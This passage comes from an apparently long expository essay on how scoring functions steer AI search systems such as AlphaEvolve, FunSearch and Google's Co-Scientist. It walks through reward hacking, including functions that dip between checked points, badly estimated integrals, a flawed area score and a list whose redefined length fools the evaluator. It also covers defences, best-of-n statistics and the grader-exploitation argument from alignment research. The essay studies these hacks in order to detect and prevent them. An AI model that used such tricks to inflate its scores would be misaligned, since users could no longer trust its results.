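No value of p removes the mathematician's worry. If the arrangements that cut every edge look nothing like those that cut 99%, partial credit will draw the search towards the wrong kind of arrangement. The person who adds partial credit is guessing that near misses resemble solutions. The best possible answer stays the same, but the scoring decision is also a decision about direction because it influences which kinds of answer the search explores.

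### How candidates exploit a score

Reward hacking, in which the score goes up without progress on the problem, is more serious. Georgiev and colleagues mention conditions such as positivity, which must hold at every point but which a program may check at only some points.

Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that never drops below zero and has the smallest possible average. The best legitimate answer is zero everywhere. An evaluator that checks only the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would also accept

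f(x) = cos(20πx) − 0.9.

This function equals 0.1 at all eleven points. Halfway between them it falls to −1.9, and its average is −0.9, lower than the average of any legitimate function. Some of the proposer's functions happen to dip between the checked points, and the search builds on those because they score better, even if the proposer never intended it. Checking 1,001 evenly spaced points would catch this function, but not cos(2000πx) − 0.9.

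Something similar happened with the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, which concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the necessary integrals numerically. In every attempt, it eventually produced a highly irregular function whose integrals were estimated so badly that its score was impossibly high. They say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size. A program can compute the integrals of such functions exactly, so this repair would narrow the search space without changing the quantity being scored.

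Another of their evaluators contained a mathematical mistake. The question was how few triangles a very large graph can have when it contains a given fraction of all possible edges. Mathematicians already know the curve that plots the minimum fraction of triangles against the fraction of edges. AlphaEvolve had to approximate this curve with 100 graphs, each giving one point on or above it. The researchers joined neighbouring points with straight lines and asked AlphaEvolve to minimize the area under those lines.

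But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points where the lines would cut off as much of these bulges as possible. Every graph was legitimate, but the total area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a correct answer.

The repair relied on the fact that the curve never falls as the fraction of edges increases and never rises with a slope greater than 3. From each point, the researchers drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. Neither line can pass below the true curve, so the area under all of them can never be smaller than the correct area. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the known answer. The researchers noticed the original mistake because they could compare the result with a known curve. On an open problem, they might have mistaken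 the result of the faulty score for a discovery.

Candidates can also interfere with the evaluator's tools. One participant in Bäuerle and colleagues' study reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Bäuerle and colleagues do not describe the code, but this is simple to do in Python, where a program can define its own kind of list and set what the standard function `len` returns for it. If an evaluator uses `len` to reward large sets, a candidate can submit a three-element list for which `len` returns one million, without changing the evaluator's code.

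### Repairs

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists several defences. The evaluator can reject programs that use certain risky Python commands, run each candidate twice to see whether it gives the same answer, and flag any that finish within microseconds, since these have probably stored the answer in advance. Users can put the scoring code in a separate file that the proposer never sees. It also recommends testing the winners after the experiment on data not used in the search.

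Each defence stops only some tricks. For example, a list with a false length uses none of the forbidden commands and gives the same answer twice. To stop it, the evaluator would have to accept only Python's standard list type or copy the answer into a plain format before measuring it. Bäuerle and colleagues quote a participant who said that closing the loopholes takes "a lot of effort".

Their interface gives users two chances to find problems before an expensive run starts. First, the user tests the initial program and the evaluator on a small scale and looks at the scores and pictures of the result. A critique model then examines the set-up, using a list of reward hacks that the AlphaEvolve team has seen before. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the model caught common hacks effectively, but they acknowledge that many of their tools were simple first versions and that evidence for their effectiveness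 is limited. Reward hacks remained common during the runs, which would make sense if the model mostly recognizes hacks that are already on its list.

During a run, users can monitor a second measure alongside the score. One mathematician asked for the best score "that has no violations", which separates real improvements from those that come from breaking a rule. Users also looked at the size of the gains, since tiny improvements could come from rounding errors or chance, while a large jump suggested a new strategy.

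A slower but more reliable evaluator can also help. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues tried one evaluator that used ordinary computer arithmetic, which is fast but rounds its results, and another that used exact fractions. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends combining the two approaches, using a fast measurement to guide the search and a slower one to confirm the best candidates.

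When a hack gets through all of this, the user stops the run, changes the set-up and starts again. If candidates that break a rule still score higher despite the penalty, *Reward hacking prevention* recommends a much larger penalty. If that fails, it recommends stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid whatever their score. This statement is a request to the proposer and doesn't change the evaluator, so a candidate that breaks the rule still gets its high score.

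### Eleven mathematicians

The most detailed evidence about how people make these repairs comes from Bäuerle and colleagues. They began by spending nine months on design work with experts inside the company, including theoretical mathematicians and machine-learning researchers. At first, these experts had to write scripts to set up an experiment and read dense text logs to follow it. The team built a web page for monitoring runs, then added the assistant that drafts experiments and the test stage. By the time outsiders joined, about 150 people at the company were using the interface each month.

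The 11 outside participants were faculty members and senior researchers from universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. Each began with a 45-minute introduction, in which the team helped them formulate their first research question. They could then run as many experiments as they liked on problems they chose in combinatorics, geometry and probability.

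The researchers interviewed participants for 45 to 60 minutes after three or four weeks of use, collected the messages in a channel that participants shared with the developers, and logged every experiment, including the evaluation functions, starting programs, running times and candidates. Two researchers independently labelled recurring patterns in the interviews and messages, then compared their labels and settled the differences.

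This method can show what people do and what frustrates them, but not whether the interface made anyone more successful, because there was no comparison group using the old commands or working without the critique model. With only 11 participants, one or two unusual people could account for a pattern. The developer ran the study, and its staff helped diagnose participants' failures, as in the hyperplane conversation. Participants also had no strict limits on computing costs, so people who pay for each run may restart less often than these participants did.

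The researchers could have used the logs, which contain every evaluation function, to count how often participants changed the scoring between runs or how many runs ended in reward hacking. They report neither number and used the logs mainly as background to the interviews. Their statement that reward hacking was frequent is therefore based on what participants said and what the team saw.

### Intentmaking

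Bäuerle and colleagues use the word *intentmaking* for the process of discovering, framing and refining a problem by running the system on it. They contrast it with ordinary AI-assisted programming, where users largely know what they want and only have to communicate it. Its counterpart is *sensemaking*, an established term for working out what a set of results means. Users in the study alternated between the two as they went round the outer loop.

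Some participants relied on this process from the start. One deliberately spent little time thinking about what they wanted because they expected it to be easier to correct the assistant's guess. Google Cloud instructs users to do nearly the opposite and decide what the score represents, how to compute it and where the computation will run before they write any evaluator code.

The word covers both finding a score that matches an existing goal and finding a new goal, though, and most of the study's examples illustrate only the first. In the hyperplane conversation, the mathematician wanted throughout to cut every edge with as few hyperplanes as possible. The participant whose list had a false length had not changed their mind about what a long list was. The discovery of hypercubes by Ellenberg's group, which Bäuerle and colleagues count among the study's published results, is a better example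 of finding a new goal. Reading a program led the group to that goal, and the change did not require a new evaluator.

The distinction affects how much of the work a better tool could remove. A more thorough critique model might prevent many of the failures caused by a faulty score, but it could not predict which unexpected result users would find interesting.

### Written or approved

An assistant model drafted the evaluation functions in the study, so "user-defined" can overstate what people contribute. One participant said they would never have got anywhere if they had had to write the code themselves, and another did not know for some time that users could edit it by hand. When users asked the assistant to change one function, it sometimes damaged the rest of the evaluation code. In the commercial version, a coding assistant similarly guides the user through the set-up, and a separate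 consultant tool advises on the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*.

A "human-written" evaluator may therefore be one that a person approved after seeing it work on a test. In the study's interface, the assistant also writes the code that draws the pictures, and many users look at these instead of the program. If the assistant has misunderstood the problem, the score and the picture may both be wrong in the same way. A mathematician who knows what a correct construction looks like can still notice the error, but probably less easily than someone who wrote the checks.

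The assistant's drafts also reflect its builders' preferences. The AlphaEvolve team wrote what it had learned into the assistant's instructions, including that kissing number problems go better in search mode. Participants who accepted a draft adopted the team's ideas about how to approach the problem, in most cases probably without knowing it.

### Steering by revision

In a diagram in Google DeepMind's white paper, a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". This describes a single run reasonably well, but the division is less clear over a series of runs, because people find flaws in their definition by looking at the candidates and then change it.

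During a run, the evaluator can only rank the candidates it receives. People steer by comparing that ranking with their own judgement of the results and revising the evaluator when the two disagree. They need information that the score doesn't contain, such as a picture of the construction, a known bound or a sense of which values would be interesting. For example, one participant knew that the interesting region was around −0.5 and could see that the run was unlikely ever to reach it.

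The final version of an evaluator is an incomplete record of what its designer wanted. In one problem about polygons, Georgiev and colleagues divided an error term by the square of the shortest side. They did this to stop candidates from cheating by moving points very close together or very far apart, and the mathematical question itself has nothing to do with short sides. Someone who read only the code could not easily tell which parts express the goal and which block a trick.

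Besides changing the evaluator between runs, people can rewrite the problem description, replace the starting program or abandon the question. Bäuerle and colleagues did not count each kind of revision separately, so their study shows that people steer through repeated changes but not how much of that steering they do by changing the evaluator.

### AlphaEvolve as an instrument

Bäuerle and colleagues argue that AlphaEvolve is more like a scientific instrument, such as an electron microscope, than an autonomous assistant. Laboratory scientists divide their time between studying nature and finding faults in their equipment, and the mathematicians similarly learned about their problem and about how AlphaEvolve behaved in parallel. On this view, adjusting a penalty or restarting a run is a form of calibration. Bäuerle and colleagues add that treating the system as an autonomous assistant was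 risky and that participants succeeded by calibrating it step by step, but this is an interpretation of the interviews, since there was no comparison group.

The comparison describes the users' behaviour well, but it is less apt for the score, which is the closest thing AlphaEvolve has to an instrument reading. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Microscopes can mislead too, but their distortions do not depend on what the user hopes to see. AlphaEvolve keeps the highest-scoring candidates, so if the evaluator overrates some kind of answer, the search will tend to find and keep such answers.

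An evaluator's calibration also carries over to new uses less well than a microscope's. A laboratory can test a microscope on an object of known size and then use it on something unfamiliar. The triangle problem allowed a similar test because the correct curve was known, but the repair applied only to that evaluator. A new problem usually needs a new evaluator, which may have different faults.

Participants seem to have understood this. They let promising runs continue to see whether simpler solutions would appear, and checked whether a good result came from a new strategy or a lucky configuration. One said the results needed "a lot of sanity checking".

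## How far a score can steer a search

An evaluator can only choose among the candidates the proposer writes, and we can use probability theory to bound how much that choice can achieve. The bound is easiest to see in the simplest method that Gideoni and colleagues compared, random sampling, which keeps the best of n independent candidates. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also put good candidates into later prompts, which changes the bound considerably.

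### Keeping the best of n

Random sampling of this kind is also known as best-of-n sampling. Researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how far it moves the output from what the proposer would have written without selection. The divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the answers that best-of-n returns, where p is an answer's probability under best-of-n and q is its probability in a single draw. It is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

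If no two candidates ever tie, the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from the answers' ranks. Let u be the fraction of the proposer's output that scores below a given answer. Best-of-n selects that answer if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and the answer could be any of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Averaging it over selected answers, for which ln u averages −1/n, gives the formula.

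The formula does not depend on the evaluator's quality, so a good score and a meaningless one move the output equally far, though towards different answers.

Keeping the best of n = 1,000 answers produces a divergence of 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that rejecting every answer below a fixed threshold produces a divergence of ln(1/w), where w is the share of answers that pass. A threshold that passes only the proposer's best 1 in 368 answers therefore produces the same divergence as keeping the best of 1,000.

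Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a model can produce the same answer more than once. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it produces. The formula is nearly exact when repeated answers are unlikely, which is plausible for long programs. But scores such as the size of a cap set are whole numbers and often tie, so selection shifts the output less than the formula suggests.

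Picking the best of n draws can suppress answers much more strongly than it can promote them. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it was in a single draw. But with n = 1,000, an answer that beats 99% of the proposer's output becomes about 23 times rarer, and an average one practically disappears. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n on the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the proposer's usual answers instead of the winners. For 1,000 draws, the bound is 992 nats.

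### Answers the proposer rarely writes

Suppose the proposer writes a certain kind of answer with probability a per draw. That kind can win only if it turns up at least once, so its chance of winning is at most 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The last column of this table gives the limit for a one-in-a-million kind:

| Draws | Divergence (nats) | Divergence (bits) | Highest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
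| 10 | 1.40 | 2.0 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 18.5 | 63% |

The limit holds for any evaluator, even one that gives this kind of answer the highest possible score. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible outputs, the best of which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The divergence soon levels off and rises again only at around 10,000 draws, when the best output starts to appear.

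Changing the prompt can help more than changing the score. If a hint raises the probability of the right kind of answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the limit on the chance of finding one in 1,000 draws rises from 0.1% to 63%. The hint about Nikodym sets may have worked this way.

Now suppose the score is independent of the kind of answer. The proposer writes algebraic constructions 90% of the time and irregular ones 10% of the time, and both kinds have the same distribution of scores. Every candidate then has the same chance of winning, so 90% of the winners are algebraic, whether n is 10 or a million. In this case, the proposer and whoever writes its prompt determine which kind of answer the search favors.

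Even if two kinds of construction have the same average score, the score may not be independent of kind. Suppose both kinds have bell-shaped scores with an average of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for algebraic constructions and 1.5 for irregular ones. In 1,000 draws of each kind, an average of about 0.2 algebraic constructions and 10 irregular ones will score above 3.5. Most winners will therefore be irregular, although the designer of the score may not have intended to favour them.

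An evaluator can also override the proposer's tendencies if the proposer generates the favoured kind of construction often enough. If the evaluator always ranks irregular constructions first, it selects one 65% of the time with 10 draws and 99.5% of the time with 50.

### Selection over many rounds

In an evolutionary search, a small preference can compound over generations. Suppose that 1% of a large population of programs belongs to a certain kind, and that its odds (its share divided by the share of all other programs) grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Its share is 1.1% after one generation, 2.6% after ten, and 54% after 50, when the odds have grown by a factor of 117.

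These numbers are invented, and three assumptions favour a strong effect: children are always of the same kind as their parents, the advantage stays constant, and the population is large enough that a rare kind does not die out by chance. Real systems break all three to some degree. FunSearch, for instance, regularly wipes half its islands, which can eliminate a kind that was slowly becoming more common.

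The calculation is the same if the advantage comes from an error in the score. If a rounding error raises the odds of a faulty kind of program by a factor of 1.1 per generation, that kind also grows from 1% to 54% in 50 generations. With a factor of 1.01, the same growth takes about 480 generations.

Repeated selection can also reach answers that a single round would almost never find. Suppose a construction requires ten changes, and the proposer makes each one once in 100 attempts. It would make all ten in one draw with a chance of one in 10²⁰. If the score improves after each change and the search keeps every improvement, the search needs an average of 100 attempts per change, or about 1,000 in total. If the score improves only after the tenth change, it gives no basis for keeping the first nine. Partial credit, as in the hyperplane problem, can therefore determine whether a search reaches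 an answer many changes away.

### What happened in 121 runs

The best evidence on what such searches do in practice comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026). The researchers recorded 121 runs of four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) on six mathematical tasks, such as circle packing, and ten tasks from AtCoder programming contests. They used five language models to propose programs and gave each run 100 iterations. They saved every prompt, every score and all 10,672 programs, so they could trace each program's ancestry and rerun parts of the search.

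The ancestries were short, with a median of six steps from a run's starting program to its best program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final result. Over six generations, an advantage of 1.1 per generation would raise the share of one kind of program only from 1% to 1.8%, and reaching 54% would require an advantage of about 2.2. A slight bias in the score has little time to accumulate in runs this short, although it might in FunSearch's much longer searches.

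Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model assign every edit the searches made to one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels matched those of a human exactly 74.5% of the time. The most common type was tuning numerical constants, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm, and 1.61 times as high for those that made the code more efficient. The ratio was 3.58 for edits that added or removed an external library, but this figure is the least reliable, because there were only 104 such edits and the check on the labels failed for this type.

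Selection shifted the mix of edits only moderately. Efficiency edits were 1.42 times as common in the ancestry of the best programs as among all edits, and tuning edits 1.27 times. Much of the search effort therefore still went to the kinds of edits the proposer tended to write.

Changing the proposer or its instructions could have a large effect. On one contest problem with a fixed scoring rule, Pelleriti and colleagues measured the share of changed lines that repeated a previously deleted line with different numbers. The share was 44% for a Gemini model and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, it was 20% when the model edited the existing program but only 2% when it rewrote the program in full. These figures come from a single problem and describe how the programs changed, which may differ from the kind of solution they reached.

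On the mathematical tasks, the best program typically ended with 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. The contest programs started long and stayed about the same size.

The searches increasingly repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of added lines restored something that an ancestor's edit had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. In one case, a model removed a cooling rate of 0.99992 from a search routine, restored it a few iterations later, then removed and restored it again. An evaluator that scores each program separately does not discourage this repetition.

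The 30% figure may overstate the repetition, however. The main text describes the lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the rate also includes lines with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. Some of the increase is also expected, because there are more deleted lines to match as a run goes on.

On mathematical tasks, ordinary parameter tuning could replace much of the later search. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model identify their adjustable constants, and let a standard statistical optimizer try 24 settings for each program. Tuning improved 22 of them. They compared 15 tuned programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 equalled or beat it. In one run on a problem about placing points so that no three form a very small triangle, the best program scored 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program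 scored 0.886. This suggests that the search often settled on the structure of its answer early and then used the score mainly to choose between settings.

The researchers also returned to 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. Almost all the new programs worked, but almost none were identical to the original. The median replay reached 76% of the original score. Pelleriti and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the gains are broadly reproducible, which may be too generous because the parent program might already have scored nearly as well. In one example, the replays scored 96% of the original by reverting to the parent's solution.

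The study doesn't directly measure how far scoring steers a search, because the researchers never changed an evaluator and reran the same task. But it suggests that the compounding example exaggerates the effect of a small preference in short runs. Short ancestries may also help explain why simple sampling did so well in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison.

### Searching against a flawed grader

So far, we have treated an error in the score as a small, constant advantage. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, argue that strong search makes errors far more dangerous than this.

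Suppose an AI system is meant to make as many diamonds as possible. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. The grader inevitably overrates some plans. If the actor aims for the highest prediction, a plan that the grader wrongly rates highly is as useful to it as one that produces diamonds. It may be more useful, because a mistaken prediction can be higher than the number of diamonds anyone could make. The more plans the actor can consider, the more likely it is to find one that exploits the grader's errors. A better grader may not solve the problem, because it would have to be right about every plan the actor might find.

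The argument applies to agents whose goal is a high grade, not to every use of grades in training, since a grade can shape an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal. Even if AlphaEvolve's proposer has no such goal, selection can still pick overrated candidates. Suppose one program in 10,000 happens to exploit a bug that gives it an unbeatable score. A search with 1,000 independent draws has about a 9.5% chance of selecting such a program, and a search with 100,000 is almost certain to select one.

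Whether more search still helps depends on how large the rare errors can be. Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's true value and an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winning score comes from the candidate's true value. With 1,000 draws, the winning score averages 4.6 and the true value 2.3. With a million draws, they rise to 6.9 and 3.4. The user should discount the winning score, but more search still finds better candidates.

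Heavy-tailed errors are rarely extremely large, but they are much more often so than errors that follow a bell curve. When the true values have no such extremes, the top-scoring candidate is usually the one with the largest error, and its true value may be no better than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves related results for language models trained to maximize a learned reward. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

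Developers often penalize such models for moving too far from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When errors in the reward are light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very unlikely, relaxing this penalty lets the true value grow without limit. But when the errors are heavy-tailed, *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that some models can achieve an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. Bugs in mathematical evaluators often resemble the heavy-tailed case, since a badly estimated integral can produce an enormous score.

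Opponents of the argument about graders mostly accept that strong search finds a grader's errors. They disagree that developers should therefore build agents that care about diamonds directly instead of agents that seek high grades. They argue that training might accidentally produce an agent that cares about pictures of diamonds, for example, and that a capable agent would pursue that goal just as effectively. Supporters reply that an agent with slightly wrong values can make mistakes but doesn't look for them, whereas an agent that wants high grades benefits from finding the grader's errors. Settling this would require comparing the size of the errors under each approach, which neither side has done.

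Another objection, more relevant to discovery systems, is that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the search won't find its errors. If the proposer writes an exploit with probability a per draw, the chance that an exploit wins a best-of-n search is at most n × a. If a is one in a million and n is 1,000, that is at most one search in 1,000. But a search over only a few candidates can still be unsafe, because the proposer may write exploits often. Exploits may also become more common during an evolutionary search, as high-scoring ones become parents.

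### Exact checkers and proxies

Even supporters of the argument accept that some graders cannot be fooled, such as one that approves only a few plans a person has already written down. They expect this protection to disappear when a grader must recognize good plans that people could not have produced themselves.

In mathematics, many solutions can be scored exactly. FunSearch found the first known cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, meaning a set in which no three vectors lie on a line. Such a set is hard to find but easy to check. Any two vectors determine the third point on their line, so a program can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. The score is the size of the set, which is exactly what mathematicians want to maximize. If the program is correct, the score contains no error for the search to exploit, however many candidates it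 tries or however strange they are, so more search can improve the best result but cannot make it worse.

An exact checker avoids false high scores, but it does not ensure that the user has asked the right question. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that passing a program test or a proof checker shows that a candidate meets the stated constraints, but does not automatically support a broader claim about the world or explain why the answer works. The cap set checker likewise does not score symmetry.

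Many evaluators precisely measure something narrower than the user's goal. Test cases can show exactly how well a program performs on those cases, but the user wants it to perform well on others. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this gap by rescoring the contest programs on AtCoder's private tests, which the search had not used. In 9 of 30 combinations of system and problem, the public score rose during the run while performance on the private tests fell. They report that this happened on at least 30% of problems for two of the four systems, but their counts show that it happened for three.

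A learned prediction, such as whether a molecule will kill bacteria, can mislead a search more easily, because it can be wrong about any molecule unlike those in its training data. But even in the contests, systems that optimized the same public score got widely different results. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points over its starting program on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's final program lost 1,610 despite improving its public score.

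## Goals stated in prose and ranked by language models

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate almost for free, with biomedicine, where every test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Code written for a programming contest can likewise be run against test cases in seconds, but no program can determine whether a drug will slow a cancer. A biomedical search that needs thousands of scores is therefore impractical if each score requires an experiment.

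Google's Co-Scientist therefore relies on judge models, which work from a goal and constraints the scientist describes in ordinary language. Nature Asia describes Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, as tools to assist researchers, not replace them. *Nature* published the papers on both systems on 19 May 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents get ready to take on the scientific method*).

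### One goal, seven agents

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate the system with a goal about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how ALS might arise from phosphorylation of the nuclear pore complex, the channel through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. In phosphorylation, an enzyme attaches a phosphate group to a protein. The scientist also asks for a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment.

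Co-Scientist turns this paragraph into a short plan that lists preferences, desired attributes and constraints. For the ALS goal, the attributes are novelty and feasibility, and the constraints are that the hypothesis should be correct and new. Co-Scientist puts the word "correct" in a prompt and a model decides what counts as correct, whereas AlphaEvolve's users would have to write code that tests for correctness.

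Seven agents, each a Gemini model with its own instructions, then divide the work. The Supervisor agent reads the plan, puts tasks in a queue and decides how much computation each other agent gets. The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and looks for intermediate assumptions that, if true, would support a hypothesis.

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first reviews ideas quickly, without a literature search, and removes those that are plainly wrong or unoriginal. It then gives the rest a longer review with a search. The agent can also split a hypothesis into its assumptions and examine each one separately. For example, given the hypothesis that an overactive enzyme blocks traffic into the nucleus by phosphorylating a pore protein, the agent could check whether the enzyme is active in nerve cells, whether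 it can reach the pore, and whether phosphorylation there would block traffic. If one assumption is false, the agent then checks whether the hypothesis depends on it.

The Ranking agent runs a tournament between the reviewed hypotheses. The Proximity agent measures how similar they are, which helps remove duplicates and match related ideas against each other. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining leading ones, simplifying them, filling their gaps or deliberately moving away from them. Each new version enters the tournament as a separate candidate instead of replacing the hypotheses it came from, so a bad revision cannot eliminate a good idea.

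Finally, the Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises recurring strengths and faults. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts in later rounds. At the end of the run, the agent writes the scientist an overview of the leading ideas.

This is an inner loop like AlphaEvolve's, with Generation and Evolution as the proposer and Reflection and Ranking as the evaluator. The scientist can step in by changing the goal, reviewing a hypothesis or adding one. But the proposer and evaluator are less separate than in AlphaEvolve, because the same family of models writes and judges the hypotheses. If Gemini is wrong about nuclear pores, the same error can affect both a hypothesis and its review.

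### How a debate changes a rating

The Ranking agent gives each new hypothesis 1,200 points and compares hypotheses in pairs. For the leading ones, the model writes a multi-turn debate about which hypothesis is more novel, more likely to be correct and easier to test, and then names a winner. Other pairs get a single comparison that uses less compute. Gottweis and colleagues use the longer debates partly because a judge model's choice can depend on which hypothesis comes first in the prompt.

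The points follow the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised to rate chess players. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the system expects A to win with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the match, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. K limits how much one match can change a rating. The example here uses K = 32, a common value in chess.

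Suppose a new hypothesis about ALS, rated 1,200, is matched against one rated 1,400. The formula gives it a 24% chance of winning. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the ratings become 1,224 and 1,376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

The Ranking agent tends to pair similar hypotheses, and it gives more matches to new and top-ranked ones. This saves computation, since the weakest ones don't need precise rankings, but an unusual hypothesis that loses its early debates may have few chances to move up.

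Elo ratings combine a judge's many separate preferences into one scale, so they also reflect the judge's biases. Suppose two hypotheses are equally good, but the judge picks the longer one three times out of four. After enough matches, the longer one will be rated about 191 points higher, the gap at which the Elo formula predicts a 75% chance of winning. A reader couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether that gap came from length or from scientific quality.

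A candidate's rating also depends on its opponents. In the example, if the hypothesis with 1,400 points beat ten newly added ones in a row, its rating would rise to about 1,467 even though its text stayed the same. Ratings from two separate tournaments are therefore not comparable unless the tournaments share some candidates.

### Who chose the criteria

Co-Scientist's default criteria for hypotheses are plausibility, novelty, testability, safety and fit to the scientist's goal. A plausible hypothesis has no obvious flaws and explains any conflict with earlier findings. A novel one does more than summarise the literature, and a testable one can be checked by experiment within the limits the researcher has set.

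Google's developers chose these defaults. A scientist can add to them or change them in plain language, as with the goal, for example by asking only for drugs that regulators have already approved. But a scientist who says nothing about a criterion accepts the developers' version of it. The defaults do not include, for example, simplicity or how much a hypothesis would explain if it were true.

The criteria also conflict, because a hypothesis that departs further from earlier findings is usually more novel but less plausible. In AlphaEvolve's evaluator, the user would have to give each measure a weight, which anyone could read in the code. In Co-Scientist, the judge model weighs the criteria anew in each debate. The scientist can write that novelty matters more than plausibility, but cannot set how much more, and two debates may apply the instruction differently.

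Unlike the other criteria, safety can stop a search before there is anything to rank. The system first reviews the goal and refuses to work on it if it classes it as dangerous, then reviews the hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues tried 1,200 adversarial goals in 40 subject areas and report that the system passed this preliminary test. Through this filter, Google influences which questions scientists can use the system to pursue. Few biologists would object if the filter blocked a request to design a toxin, but it might also block someone who studies toxins to treat poisoning.

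### What the ratings were tested against

Gottweis and colleagues first examined how the judge's ratings changed as the system worked on each of 203 research goals. For each goal, they ordered the hypotheses by creation time and divided them into ten equal groups. Both the best rating in a group and the average of its ten best tended to be higher in later groups, which the system wrote after more computation.

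This pattern could come from better hypotheses or from hypotheses adapted to what the judge ranks highly. Later hypotheses can adapt more easily because the Meta-review agent passes on a summary of what succeeded and failed in earlier debates. If the judge ranks hypotheses with detailed mechanisms higher, the proposer will write more of them, whether or not the mechanisms exist. The rankings may still be useful, but they cannot show on their own that the hypotheses have improved.

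The comparison with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives some evidence from outside the tournament. The researchers checked responses against the known answers to these questions and found that highly rated responses were correct more often than poorly rated ones. On the hardest part of the set, choosing the top-rated response to each question gave the correct answer 78.4% of the time.

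So the ratings give some indication of whether an answer is correct, at least for questions of this kind. But the judge put a wrong answer first in more than a fifth of cases, on questions that specialists had already settled. Open research questions are probably harder to judge, because the literature the model learned from doesn't contain the answers. GPQA also gives no credit for novelty, so a judge that does well on it could still fail to recognise a true idea that contradicts established science.

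Seven biomedical experts supplied 15 difficult goals and their best guess at a solution to each. For a closer comparison with people, the researchers entered these guesses in the tournament alongside answers from several other language models. As Co-Scientist used more computation, its hypotheses came to rank above both the experts' guesses and the other models' answers. Two of the newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek's R1, were competitive with much less computation.

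The same type of judge model ranked the experts and the machines, so this result has the same weakness as the first. The judge may also favour the system's style of writing. An expert's best guess could be a few sentences, while Co-Scientist's hypotheses were revised over several rounds to meet these criteria. A fairer test would rewrite all the entries in one format and length before ranking them.

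The researchers also had Co-Scientist work on the experts' guesses. The resulting hypotheses improved over time and eventually overtook those it had produced alone. The same kind of judge rated both sets, so the difference came from the starting point. A bias towards the system's prose cannot easily explain this result, because the system had revised both sets. The result suggests that an expert can steer the search by contributing a candidate, much as a good smaller graph improved the search for larger ones.

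For 11 of the 15 goals, experts ranked the answers and rated them for novelty and impact without knowing which system had written each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank of the models, 2.36, where 1 was the top rank. It averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

This is the best evidence that the judge model's preferences overlap with those of specialists, but it is limited. With 11 ratings, one expert moving one answer by one place changes the average rank by 0.09. A rank of 2.36 also means experts quite often preferred another model's answer, and 3.09 for impact is close to the middle of the scale. The experts also rated the ideas only on paper, so they could share the judge's mistakes about which would work.

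All these tests used Gemini 2.0. A newer model might judge more reliably, but its ratings would need a new comparison with experts' ratings, because changing the model changes the evaluator even if the scientist's goal stays the same.

### Leukaemia and liver fibrosis

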